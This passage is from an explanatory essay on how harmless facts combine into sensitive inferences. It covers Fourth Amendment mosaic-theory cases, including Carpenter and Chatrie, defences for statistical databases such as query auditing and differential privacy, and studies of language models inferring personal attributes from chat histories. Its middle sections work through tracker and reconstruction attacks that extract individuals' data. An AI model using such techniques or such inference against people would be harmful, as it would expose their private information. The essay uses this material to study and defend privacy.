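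The computer scientist Steven Bellovin and three co-authors thought that machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data and use them to make predictions, could help with the threshold (Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, *When Enough is Enough*, 2013). In the Nokia Mobile Data Challenge, a research competition, such programs had estimated people's gender, marital status, occupation and age from where their phones had been. Bellovin wrote in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) that he and his co-authors had asked whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, at what point the mosaic forms.

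Results like Nokia's answer the first question fairly well. The second is harder because a program's accuracy depends on both the attribute and the length of tracking, and someone must still decide how much accuracy is too much. As a made-up example, suppose that 2% of drivers are being treated for cancer, and that each weekly trip to a certain hospital triples the odds that a driver is one of them.

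| Weekly trips so far | Probability of cancer treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 83% |

A judge who set the threshold at 50% would stop the tracking in the fourth week, and one who set it at 75% would stop it in the fifth. But a program could probably work out where the driver lives after a night or two, and a single trip to an abortion clinic might be revealing even without a program. Courts can use measurements to estimate what a given number of days is likely to reveal about a given attribute, but not to find one number of days that is right for every attribute.

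### Seven days of phone records and a city from the air

The Supreme Court settled on a number in *Carpenter v. United States*, but took it from the facts of the case rather than from measurements of this kind. Police investigating robberies had obtained a suspect's cell-site records, which show roughly where a phone was each time it connected to the network. The Court held that acquiring seven days of these records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". In a footnote, it left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant. Seven days was the period covered by an order to one phone company, while another company had handed over 127 days of records. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, called the result an "arbitrary 6-day cutoff".

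Three years later the full Fourth Circuit decided *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, in which community activists challenged a police surveillance programme. Aircraft had photographed about 90% of Baltimore for around 12 hours a day, weather permitting. Each person appeared as little more than a dot, and nobody could follow a dot through the night. The court still found, by 8 votes to 7, that using the images was a search. A dot that leaves the same house every morning is probably someone who lives there, and the police could match the dots with footage from cameras on the ground. The majority relied on what the programme enabled the police to deduce, not on how long officers had watched any one person.

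Other courts have disagreed about the mosaic theory. Fairbanks's *Masterpiece or Mess* lists decisions that applied it to license plate readers, pole cameras and phone metadata, among other things, and others that declined to apply it. In 2022 the First Circuit split 3–3 over a utility-pole camera that had filmed the front of a house for eight months.

Scholars also disagreed about whether courts should keep counting days. In *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Dorf on Law, 2020), the law professor Matthew Tokson accepted Kerr's case against the strong form of the theory but wanted judges to keep considering how much data the police had collected. Tokson observed that line-drawing problems exist in virtually every area of law. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of lower-court decisions, argued instead that the kind of information should matter more than the number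 of days, because counting days gives only arbitrary lines.

### Two hours in *Chatrie*

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security cameras showed him approaching while apparently talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company, in this case Google, to hand over data about every phone that was inside a given area at a given time. Google's Location History service recorded the position of a user's phone about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and more than 500 million people had turned it on.

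The police narrowed the data in three steps. Google first gave them nameless records for the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. For nine of these, it then supplied two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle. Finally it named three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. (Since July 2025 Google has kept this data on users' own devices, and says it can no longer answer such warrants.)

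The government mainly argued that obtaining two hours of data isn't a search because the data reveals too little. It pointed out in its brief that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show the reason for the visit. This argument uses *Maynard*'s reasoning in favor of the police. If only a whole month of data is revealing, the police should be free to take a small piece of it.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, first argued that even a small amount of location data can be sensitive. A single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer is private, and a geofence lets officers pick such a place and see who was there. They could do the same with a gun show or a political rally.

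Kagan's second answer applied even to data that revealed little. The idea that protection begins only when an intrusion "goes too far" comes from the law on regulating property, and she wrote that the Court had never applied it to searches. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has searched the house. In *Katz*, the 1967 case behind the modern privacy test, the police had obtained only 18 minutes of recordings.

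The government also conceded that following someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but added that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that the legality of a search can't depend on what it finds, because officers do not know in advance what the data will show. This largely answers Kerr's worry about the officer, at least for phone location records, because the officer can know before making the request that it is a search.

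The opinion's reasoning about the database matters most for other kinds of records. The police obtained two hours of location data, but they could choose those hours from a nearly complete record. Kagan called this choice "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit on its intrusive powers." Police who tail someone for two hours learn only what happens in that time, whereas with Location History they can wait until they know which hours matter.

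Three footnotes deal with duration:

- **Footnote 8** corrects the dissent's account of *Carpenter*, which sometimes treated that case as one about 127 days of data. The holding covered any request for seven days or more.
- **Footnote 9** lists the problems with a "grace period". If the limit were six hours, an officer might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. State and federal investigators might each claim a separate allowance.
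- **Footnote 10** answers the point that the geofence centred on a public place. It also covered a church, and the second step had no geographical limit. The data from that step showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

Kagan's footnote 9 has much in common with Kerr's questions about length and grouping. According to Tokson's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (Dorf on Law, 2026), Kerr had filed a brief on the government's side and had argued in a 2025 book that geofence data deserves no protection because users share it voluntarily. Both Kerr and Kagan refused to add up the hours, but Kerr's approach would have made none of the requests a search, while Kagan's made all of them searches.

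### The dissent and the votes

Alito now dissented. He argued that *Carpenter* rested on the expectation that nobody will secretly monitor a person for a very long time, and that two hours of data could not reveal the whole of anyone's movements. He admitted that the line might be hard to draw but, repeating a word from his *Jones* opinion, said two hours was "surely" on the permitted side. He added that if the data happened to show Chatrie in a private place, a court could exclude that part of the evidence and keep the rest.

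This is a persuasive reading of *Carpenter*, since the Court expressly left shorter periods open. The proposed remedy is weaker, because excluding evidence from a trial doesn't protect the other people in the geofence, whose trips to a hospital the police have already seen. Duration is also a rough measure of how much data there is. At one reading every two minutes, two hours of Location History contains about 60 readings, accurate to 20 metres. A week of cell-site records at Carpenter's average rate would contain about 700, each locating the phone only to an area of one-eighth to four square miles.

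Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result, because he considered the location records Chatrie's property. He wondered why two hours of digital tracking should invade privacy when two hours of tailing does not. Of the three dissenters, only Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Alito's argument about duration. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have taken the case.

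The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie's conviction will probably stand either way, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant later found to be defective.

### Whether the mosaic theory survives

The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory. If two hours of tracking is enough, there is no need to argue about longer periods. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar writing for TeachPrivacy (2026), concludes more cautiously that the length of surveillance isn't decisive. Michael Dreeben, who argued *Carpenter* for the government, calls the decision "narrow and incremental" in Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, because it mainly removed a time limit from an existing protection. Kerr found it surprising and expansive,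 and said in *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data* that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

In Dorf on Law's *What is Fourth Amendment Law Going Forward?* (2026), Tokson reads the opinion as shifting to an approach that Gray and Citron proposed in 2013. Under this approach, a court considers whether a technology could produce extensive and revealing surveillance, and treats even a minute of its use accordingly. An attorney at the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, made a similar point in The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target*, saying that the justices focused on what was in the database and not only on what the police accessed.

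This reading seems the best one. Kagan never mentions the mosaic theory, but part of her argument depends on the fact behind it, that movements reveal more together than separately. She worries that the government can reach "all of a cell-phone user's movements", which would otherwise be no worse than reaching a few of them. But she rejects using that fact to set a minimum below which the police may take any amount of data, so the minimum no longer applies to phone location data.

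The duration of surveillance may still matter where no database exists at the start. In Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), Tokson regrets the Court's suggestion that duration never matters. A police officer may photograph a house from the pavement, so it is hard to explain what is wrong with keeping a hidden camera on a pole outside for a year without mentioning how long it was there.

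Licence plate readers are a difficult case in between. Flock Safety, the largest US supplier, has at least 90,000 cameras, which record about 20 billion plates a month. The company maintains that its cameras only take isolated pictures of vehicles in public view, whereas a phone goes indoors with its owner. Kagan used that distinction to set *Knotts* aside. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) doubt that the distinction can hold, because someone who records everyone entering and leaving a clinic hardly needs to track them inside. However, Coin Center's *Flock is different* reports that a federal court rejected a challenge to the 176 cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, earlier in 2026.

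### The amount gathered or the record opened

*Carpenter* came close to a quantity rule, under which protection begins once someone has gathered more than a certain amount of information. *Chatrie* came close to an access rule, which protects a record that can reveal a great deal as soon as someone opens it, however little they take from it.

With the threshold at 50%, a quantity rule would not apply to Robin's evening until the third request, about the cheese. Someone could read the first two requests freely, or perhaps read two today and two next week. An access rule would apply as soon as someone opened Robin's history, even to read a single recipe. It is much harder to get around, and nobody has to calculate a running probability to apply it.

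But an access rule restricts a lot of harmless reading, and someone has to decide which records are revealing enough to protect. Alito pointed out that bank records can show donations, medical visits and nights out, yet the Court's older decisions let the police obtain them without a warrant. He also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and the majority gave no clear answer. An access rule also doesn't settle what happens once the reader has permission. Solove cites a study in which 98% of warrant reviews ended in approval, after a median of three minutes.

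An assistant with memory needs both a rule that protects any amount of data and a rule that depends on how much has accumulated. Its stored history resembles Google's database, because anyone who can search it can pick out the revealing part in hindsight. A conversation in progress is more like the camera on the pole, because it starts with no record to search and the risk grows with each message.

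A company would have to adopt such rules by choice or under some other law, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. It covers a private party's search only if the party acts as the government's instrument or agent, as Gorsuch noted that Google did when it searched its records for the police. Dreeben points out that *Chatrie* leaves open whether the government may buy revealing data from brokers. The Court did not rule on chat histories either, but Kagan compared Location History to emails and documents that users regard as their own, so the police would probably need a warrant to demand Robin's history from the assistant's operator. The Fourth Amendment would not apply if the operator ran its own program over that history every night to find pregnant customers.

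## Statistical databases: checking each query against the earlier ones

For statistical databases, computer scientists can calculate whether harmless facts would combine into a damaging one, which courts could only argue about. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the average pay of nurses, while keeping each person's record secret. Each question is a query, and the people it covers are its query set.

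Suppose a firm has ten employees, and its payroll database refuses any query about fewer than three people. A manager asks for the total salary of all ten, which is £400,000, and then for the total salary of the nine who joined before June, which is £352,000. Both groups are large enough, so the database answers both queries, and the manager can subtract one total from the other to learn that the tenth employee earns £48,000.

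Sometimes the second total is just the same count taken later. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer that pays for health benefits and can see how many of its staff are receiving prenatal care. The count doesn't identify anyone, but if it goes up on the day an employee takes off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess why. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer) explains that harmless-looking statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them, and that someone who correlates enough of these statistics can infer sensitive facts about one person.

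### Why a minimum group size fails

The firm could also refuse queries that cover nearly everybody. It would then answer only queries that cover between $k$ and $n-k$ people, where $k$ is the minimum group size and $n$ is the number of people in the database. With ten employees and a minimum of three, it would answer only queries that cover three to seven people, so it would refuse both of the manager's queries.

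*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this doesn't help much. Its example is an invented university college with 12 people and a database that answers only queries about groups of two to ten. Someone knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants to know her salary. The database refuses a query about her alone, but it reports that the five women earn a total of $90,000 and that the four who are not computer science professors earn a total of $75,000. Dodd therefore earns $15,000.

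The description "women who are not computer science professors" is what Jan Schlörer, who discovered this attack, called a tracker. An attacker has to build a new one for each target out of facts about that person. Dorothy Denning and her co-authors found a more powerful kind, the general tracker, which works for everyone in the database. In the invented college, "men" is one:

| Query | People | Total salary |
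|---|---|---|
| Men, plus any female computer science professor | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus any female computer science professor | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |

Together, the first two queries count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the last two totals from the first two leaves her salary, $15,000. To find someone else's salary, the attacker replaces Dodd's description in the first two queries with that person's and keeps everything else the same.

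Any description that fits between $2k$ and $n-2k$ people is a general tracker. One can exist even when the minimum group size $k$ is a quarter of the database, and an attack with a pair of trackers can work when it is as large as a third. A database of 1,000 people that refused every query about fewer than 250 would be close to useless for research, and it could still reveal individual salaries. An attacker can also find a tracker by guessing. Denning and colleagues cite a calculation by Schlörer that, under simplifying assumptions, more than 99% of the possible query sets often correspond to trackers. They concluded that a database can't offer both exact statistics about arbitrary groups and complete secrecy.

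A minimum group size has the same weakness as a turn-level check, because each query about Dodd's colleagues is as unremarkable as Robin's question about cheese.

### Auditing the history of queries

An obvious improvement is to compare each new query with the earlier ones. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) studied how users can compromise a database with a series of queries. As a defence, it considered limiting how many people any two queries may share. According to a survey by Adam and Wortmann (1989), if every query covers at least $K$ people and no two queries share more than $r$, an attack needs at least $1 + (K-1)/r$ queries. With groups of at least 100 and overlaps of at most 20, that is six queries, which an attacker could easily make. The rule also blocks useful work, because a hospital could not release figures both for all its patients and for those who had a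 particular treatment.

Comparing queries two at a time can also miss a combination of three. Suppose a user learns from three successive queries that Anna and Ben together earn £90,000, Ben and Cleo together earn £80,000, and Anna and Cleo together earn £100,000. No two of these answers are enough to work out anyone's salary. With all three, the user can add the first and third totals and subtract the second to get £110,000, which is twice Anna's salary.

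Query auditing catches this case. The best-known method is Audit Expert, which Chin and Özsoyoğlu published in 1982 for queries that ask for sums:

1. The auditor keeps a log of every query that the database has answered for a user.
2. It treats each answer as an equation, and writes the equation as a row of numbers, with a 1 for each person in the query set and a 0 for everyone else.
3. When a new query arrives, the auditor adds it as another row and simplifies the rows by adding and subtracting them, as one solves simultaneous equations at school.
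4. If some row ends up with a single non-zero entry, the answers together would fix that person's value, and the auditor refuses the query. Otherwise the database answers it and the row stays in the log.

For Anna, Ben and Cleo, the third query would produce

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row on the right isolates one person, so all three salaries would come out and the auditor refuses.

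The cost depends heavily on the kind of data and on what the auditor tries to prevent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2002), in *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, give these results for $m$ queries about $n$ people:

| What the auditor prevents | Kind of values | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning an exact value | Real numbers without limits | At most about $n^2$ steps per query, $mn^2$ in all |
| Learning a narrow range | Real numbers within known limits | About $mn^{5.5}$ steps |
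| Learning an exact value | Yes or no | NP-hard |
| Learning a narrow range | Whole numbers within known limits | NP-hard |

NP-hard means that no known method stays fast in every case as the database grows, although programs may still solve many practical cases. Yes-or-no values are harder to audit because they rule out so many possibilities. If "yes" counts as 1 and two people's values add up to 2, both must be "yes", but Audit Expert would classify the sum as safe. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) later worked out which kinds of query an auditor can handle efficiently when an attribute has only finitely many values.

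The second row of the table matters because Audit Expert detects only inferences of exact values. Li and colleagues give the example of a company whose car models A and C together sold 200 units, while A and B together sold 4,200. Sales can't be negative, so A sold at most 200, and B sold between 4,000 and 4,200. An asker now knows B's sales to within 5%, but Audit Expert would not flag the queries. In the terms used for Robin, Audit Expert has a threshold of 100%, so it would allow the inference of a pregnancy at a probability of 79%.

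Audit Expert also can't account for facts that nobody has given it. Two users with separate logs can share their answers, and a user may already know a colleague's salary. The administrator can enter such facts by hand, but only the ones they think of. Adam and Wortmann describe a more ambitious design that would keep a profile of what each group of users knew from earlier queries and other sources. In 1989 they knew of no complete working version.

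### When a refusal gives the answer away

An advantage of Audit Expert is that its refusals reveal nothing about the salaries. Its rows show who is in each query set and contain no salaries, so the asker could have predicted every refusal. An auditor that uses the true answer to decide whether to refuse can reveal the information it is meant to protect.

Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the numbers of times that three patients went to hospital last year. An asker requests the largest of the three and learns that

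$$\max(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 5.$$

The asker then requests $\max(x_1, x_2)$. If the true answer is 5, the database can give it safely, because $x_3$ could still be anything up to 5. If the true answer is lower, answering would reveal that $x_3$ is 5, so the auditor refuses. Because the auditor refuses only in that case, an asker who knows how it works can conclude from the refusal that the third patient went to hospital five times.

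Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed simulatable auditing as a remedy in 2005. The auditor must decide whether to answer using only what the asker already knows: the earlier queries, their answers and the new query. In the hospital example, it considers every answer still possible, from 0 to 5. Since any answer below 5 would expose $x_3$, it refuses, even if the true answer is 5. The asker could have run the same procedure and predicted the refusal, so the asker learns nothing from it.

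As a result, the auditor refuses some harmless queries. A true answer of 5 would expose nobody, but making an exception for it would bring back the leak. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes an alternative in which the auditor works out everything a refusal reveals and takes that into account when judging later queries, just as it would with an answer.

### Blurred answers and the reconstruction attack

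A database could also add a small error to every answer. If each total is off by a few thousand pounds, subtracting one from another no longer gives anyone's exact salary. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that this can fail badly if the errors are too small or the queries too many. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result.

Each of $n$ people has a secret value, either 0 or 1, such as whether they have a certain illness. The attacker knows enough about everyone to describe any group, and asks how many people in the group have the illness. Every answer may be wrong by up to $\alpha n$, so with 100 people and $\alpha = 0.05$, each count may be off by as many as five.

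The attacker asks about every possible group and picks any list of guesses that is consistent with all the answers. Such a list can be wrong about at most $4\alpha n$ people. If it were wrong about more, over $2\alpha n$ of its mistakes would be of the same type, such as listing ill people as healthy. The attacker has already asked about the group made up of exactly those people. The true count for that group and the count according to the list differ by more than $2\alpha n$, so they can't both be within $\alpha n$ of the answer, and the attacker would have discarded the list. With 100 people and counts that are off by up to five, the attacker gets at least 80 people right.

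That is less impressive for a rare illness. If only two of the 100 people have it, an attacker who guesses "healthy" for everyone gets 98 right without making any queries. The attack also needs $2^{100}$ queries, far more than any database could answer.

Dinur and Nissim's second attack is much more practical. It makes a number of random queries roughly proportional to $n$, then finds its guesses with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. It works when the errors in the answers are well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people. The bound on the number of wrong guesses is proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

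Some of the researchers behind *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* successfully attacked Diffix with such methods. Diffix is a family of commercial systems designed to add less noise than the theory seemed to require. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census because of a larger demonstration it ran in 2018. Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary of the lesson: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

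They also warn that a database can resist reconstruction without properly protecting people's privacy. If it answers all queries using a random half of its records, no attacker can recover the other half, but the answers may reveal everything about the people in the half it uses.

### A budget for privacy loss

Differential privacy grew out of the reconstruction result. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what the database releases. Take two databases that are identical except for Robin's record. A method of answering is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every possible answer,

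$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{first database})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{second database})} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, like the ones for Robin's four requests. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it can't exceed about 1.105, so one answer hardly changes what an observer should believe about Robin's record. The database achieves this by adding random noise to its answers. For a count, the noise is typically about $1.4/\varepsilon$, or 14 people at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

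The ratios multiply over several answers, so the values of $\varepsilon$ add up:

$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} \times \cdots \times e^{\varepsilon_k} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \cdots + \varepsilon_k}.$$

Ten answers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ therefore have a total privacy loss of at most 1.0, and together they can change the odds by a factor of at most $e^{1.0}$, about 2.7. An observer who put the chance that Robin is pregnant at 2% could raise it to 5.3% at most. With a hundred such answers, the total loss could reach 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and no longer rules out the observer becoming nearly certain.

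The organisation that runs the database can treat the total privacy loss as a budget and divide it among the queries. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that the losses still add up this way when an asker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The database stops answering when the budget runs out. This refusal reveals nothing about the data if the privacy loss for each query was set in advance without looking at the data.

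Answers become less accurate as the number of queries grows. To answer 100 counts within a total budget of 1.0, the database has to add noise of about 141 people to each, which is acceptable for a city but too much for a hospital ward. Steinke proves that no bound better than the simple sum holds in the worst case, but also shows that this case is rare. In the example that attains the bound, all the random errors must be positive, which happens about once in a thousand times with ten answers. Looser versions of differential privacy ignore such rare events and so need less noise. Differential privacy is well enough established that the US standards agency NIST has issued official guidance, Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025).

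The bound limits only what the release reveals through Robin's own record. If a study finds that most people who ask about pasteurised cheese are pregnant, an observer can apply the finding to Robin even if Robin took no part in the study.

### From queries to conversation

An assistant needs a record of earlier messages to check a whole conversation, just as an auditor needs a record of earlier queries. The three salaries also show that comparing each new message with earlier ones one at a time isn't enough. Keeping a record is riskier for conversations, because someone could infer Robin's pregnancy from a log of Robin's messages, whereas Audit Expert's log shows which groups a user asked about but contains no salaries.

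Refusals can inform in a conversation too. Suppose a manager asks Robin's assistant whether Tuesday's appointment is medical. If the assistant says "no" about haircuts and declines to answer only about clinics, then declining means "yes". Under the rule of Kenthapadi and colleagues, it would decide before opening the calendar, and decline to discuss haircuts as well. Warnings and deletions can have the same effect. A notice that a conversation now reveals a health condition tells anyone who can see the screen, and if an operator publishes chat logs after removing only the conversations about illness, the gaps show who was ill. (A user's own refusal to answer an assistant's question may also be a clue.)

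Adding noise is much harder, because Robin needs advice about the cheeses on the list, and an assistant given a slightly false question would be little use. An operator can publish differentially private statistics about its users, such as how many ask about pregnancy, but that doesn't protect Robin from someone who reads the transcript.

Differential privacy can add up the losses from successive queries because the database controls the random noise in every answer. A user's messages have no such noise, so nothing limits how much the next one reveals. On the scale of $\varepsilon$, Robin's four requests total 5.2, since their combined likelihood ratio was 180, and the question about queasy mornings alone would have used up a budget of 1.0. But these figures are estimates of what Robin has already revealed. Adding them up can also understate what linked remarks reveal together, since the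 appointment in suite 410 and the tenant directory would each score almost zero.

A database also has a fixed list of columns, and each query specifies exactly which records it covers, so an auditor can write down the equations or go through every possible answer from 0 to 5. Nobody can write an equation for a question about declining wine, or list everything Robin might type next and every attribute it might bear on. A conversation-level check therefore has to rely on a person's or a model's judgement about what the words suggest, and that judgement can be wrong in ways that row reduction can't.

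Outside knowledge causes the most trouble. Differential privacy handles it fairly well because its bound holds whatever odds the observer starts from. Auditing does not, because the auditor has to know what the asker knows. A check on conversations has the same problem as auditing, and the relevant knowledge includes which cheeses doctors warn pregnant women about, which clinic is in suite 410, and what Robin's manager noticed at lunch. The check can estimate what a particular observer would infer from the record, but it can't guarantee that nobody could infer more.

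## What chat histories reveal about the people who wrote them

The likelihood ratios for Robin's four requests were made up. To find out what real messages reveal, researchers give a language model a person's text, have it guess facts about the writer, and compare the guesses with the known facts. This measures how much the whole history reveals. To show that an inference is aggregate-only, they would also have to test each message by itself, which researchers who study chat histories have mostly not done.

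### Guessing facts about Reddit users

The usual method comes from *Beyond Memorization* (2023), in which Robin Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 real Reddit profiles. Human labellers first read the profiles, recorded what they could infer about eight attributes of the writers, such as age, income, location and relationship status, and rated how hard each inference was. The models then read the comments and gave up to three guesses per attribute. GPT-4 did best, matching the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its three guesses 95.2% of the time, even though the labellers had extra information. It was also about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than the labellers.

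Because the labels record what a human reader could already infer, the scores show that GPT-4 could do the work of a patient person more quickly and cheaply. They are weak evidence about facts that the labellers couldn't work out, and accuracy fell as the difficulty ratings rose. GPT-4 also read each person's comments together, so a profile in which one comment gave the answer away counts the same as a profile that needed twenty.

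### What people state outright

Users state many of the personal facts in their chat histories outright, so no inference is needed. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) counted such disclosures in 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links. A language model searched only the users' messages for private data, such as addresses, names, medical conditions and passwords, and found some in 8,131 conversations, or about 8%. Location accounted for 39% of the findings and health for less than 4%.

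Zaman and Garimella found far more disclosure in the complete ChatGPT histories of people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan than has been found in publicly shared conversations. A model flagged 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. This figure is hard to compare with the one for shared conversations, which counts conversations rather than messages. More than half of what the model flagged concerned jobs and education, everyday habits, or moods, and a stricter definition of personal information would exclude much of that. People also probably avoid sharing a conversation publicly if they notice something private in it.

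Users rarely stated the most sensitive attributes. Physical health made up 3.9% of the flagged messages, mental health 1.4% and sexual orientation 0.1%. Mollaeefar and colleagues left religion, political opinion and sexual orientation out of their categories because people rarely disclose them directly and judging whether the context implies them is subjective. Either method might flag Robin's queasy stomach as a health disclosure, but neither would record a pregnancy.

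Users keep disclosing information over time. In the long shared conversations, 60% of the findings fell in the last quarter of the user's messages. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less careful as they get comfortable, but acknowledge that some tasks need specific details late. Disclosures were spread much more evenly over whole histories, with 52% of the average user's flagged messages in the first half. In both cases, a check that stopped after the first few messages would miss a lot.

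Private data also turned up in 20% of the conversations that were too long for the model to read at once, compared with 8% overall. But part of this difference comes from the method. The program cut each long conversation into chunks of about 15,000 characters and judged each chunk separately. It counted the conversation if any chunk contained private data, so a conversation of ten chunks had ten chances to be counted.

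The researchers asked the model to consider combinations of quasi-identifiers, which are facts such as an employer or a postcode that don't identify a person alone but can do so together. However, the model could only combine facts in the same chunk. If the appointment in suite 410 were in the second chunk and the tenant directory in the seventh, the program couldn't connect them.

Three privacy experts also reviewed 200 of the conversations. The model had caught 69% of those in which at least two experts found private data. Its search for disclosures most often missed job titles and employers that had to be inferred in several steps.

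### How much better than guessing?

To test inference, Zaman and Garimella then removed the messages in which users declared facts such as their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The model guessed each user's age bracket, gender and country from the first 5% of their history, then from the first 10%, the first 15% and so on, up to the whole history.

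A useful comparison is a program that ignores the text and always gives the most common answer. In this sample of 1,057 people, it would label everyone as a man from India aged 25 to 34. The accuracies below follow from the results Zaman and Garimella give for each group of users.

| Attribute | Always the commonest answer | Llama, whole history | Median share of history needed |
|---|---|---|---|
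| Country | 43% | 81% | 5% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% | 5% |
| Age bracket | 40% | 52% | 70% |

The model could infer a lot about users' countries but much less about their gender and age. The last column shows when its answer became correct and stayed correct, counting only the users for whom this happened.

The 5% for gender does not prove that a few messages are enough, because two-thirds of the users were men, and a program that always answered "male" would also have been right about all of them from the first 5% onwards. Women are a better test, because the model tended to assume that users were men. The median for women was 20% of the history and the mean was 37%. Even with the whole history, the model identified only half of the women correctly.

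One message may often be enough to reveal a user's country. Zaman and Garimella found that Portuguese identified the Brazilian users, and a single request in Portuguese would identify them as well as a thousand would.

Age looks most like an inference that builds up from many clues, since it took 70% of the median user's history to infer their age bracket. However, the answer may also come late because a single revealing message came late. Suppose a user with 1,000 messages asks for help with a university entrance exam in message 700. A model given longer and longer portions of the history will start to get the age right at 70%, just as it would if hundreds of small clues had accumulated. Only testing message 700 by itself could distinguish the two cases.

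The beginning of the curve has a similar problem. The donors sent an average of about 1,000 messages each, so when the model makes its first guess, at 5% of an average history, it has already read around 50 messages. That is more than ten times as much as Robin wrote in the example.

Zaman and Garimella write that a message may look harmless in isolation while a long history adds up to "an unmistakable demographic footprint". That may well be true, but they tested only the claim about long histories.

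For 212 of the Indian users, the study also compared ChatGPT histories with Google searches and YouTube activity, and added more sensitive attributes such as religion, income and voting preference. The guesses were scored with weighted F1, which penalises both missed and wrong answers and is 1 for a perfect result.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
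| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The 0.71 for religion is less impressive than it looks because about 80% of India's population is Hindu. If the sample were similar, a program that answered "Hindu" for everyone would score about the same. Chats were the best source for voting preference and education. Zaman and Garimella think this is because people explain their circumstances to a chatbot but type only a few words into a search box.

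### One conversation about mental health

With real users, researchers only know what people are willing to report. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, avoided this by inventing the conversations but not the people:

1. They drew 240 profiles from a large US government health survey. Each profile contained 21 attributes, and the survey answers served as the correct labels.
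2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person in the profile. Its instructions were to treat personal information as private by default and to stay vague about anything too sensitive.
3. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that couldn't see the profile. The conversations had about 12 user messages on average.
4. GPT-5.4 then read the whole transcript and, following the method of *Beyond Memorization*, gave up to three guesses for each attribute.

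The model found enough evidence to guess about nine of the 21 attributes in an average conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. The first figure is lower than GPT-4's score on Reddit, but the Reddit test covered different attributes and took its correct answers from what a reader had worked out, rather than from a survey. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that newer models are worse at inference.

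Accuracy varied a lot between attributes:

| Attribute | Conversations with a guess, of 240 | First guess right | First guess right, as a share of all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 234 | 95% | 93% |
| Now in counselling | 226 | 89% | 84% |
| Level of distress | 230 | 65% | 62% |
| How often they get support | 164 | 40% | 27% |
| Marital status | 107 | 93% | 42% |
| Age | 113 | 87% | 41% |
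| Occupation | 108 | 65% | 29% |
| Sex | 61 | 100% | 25% |
| Sexual orientation | 43 | 93% | 17% |
| Pregnancy | 0 | – | 0% |

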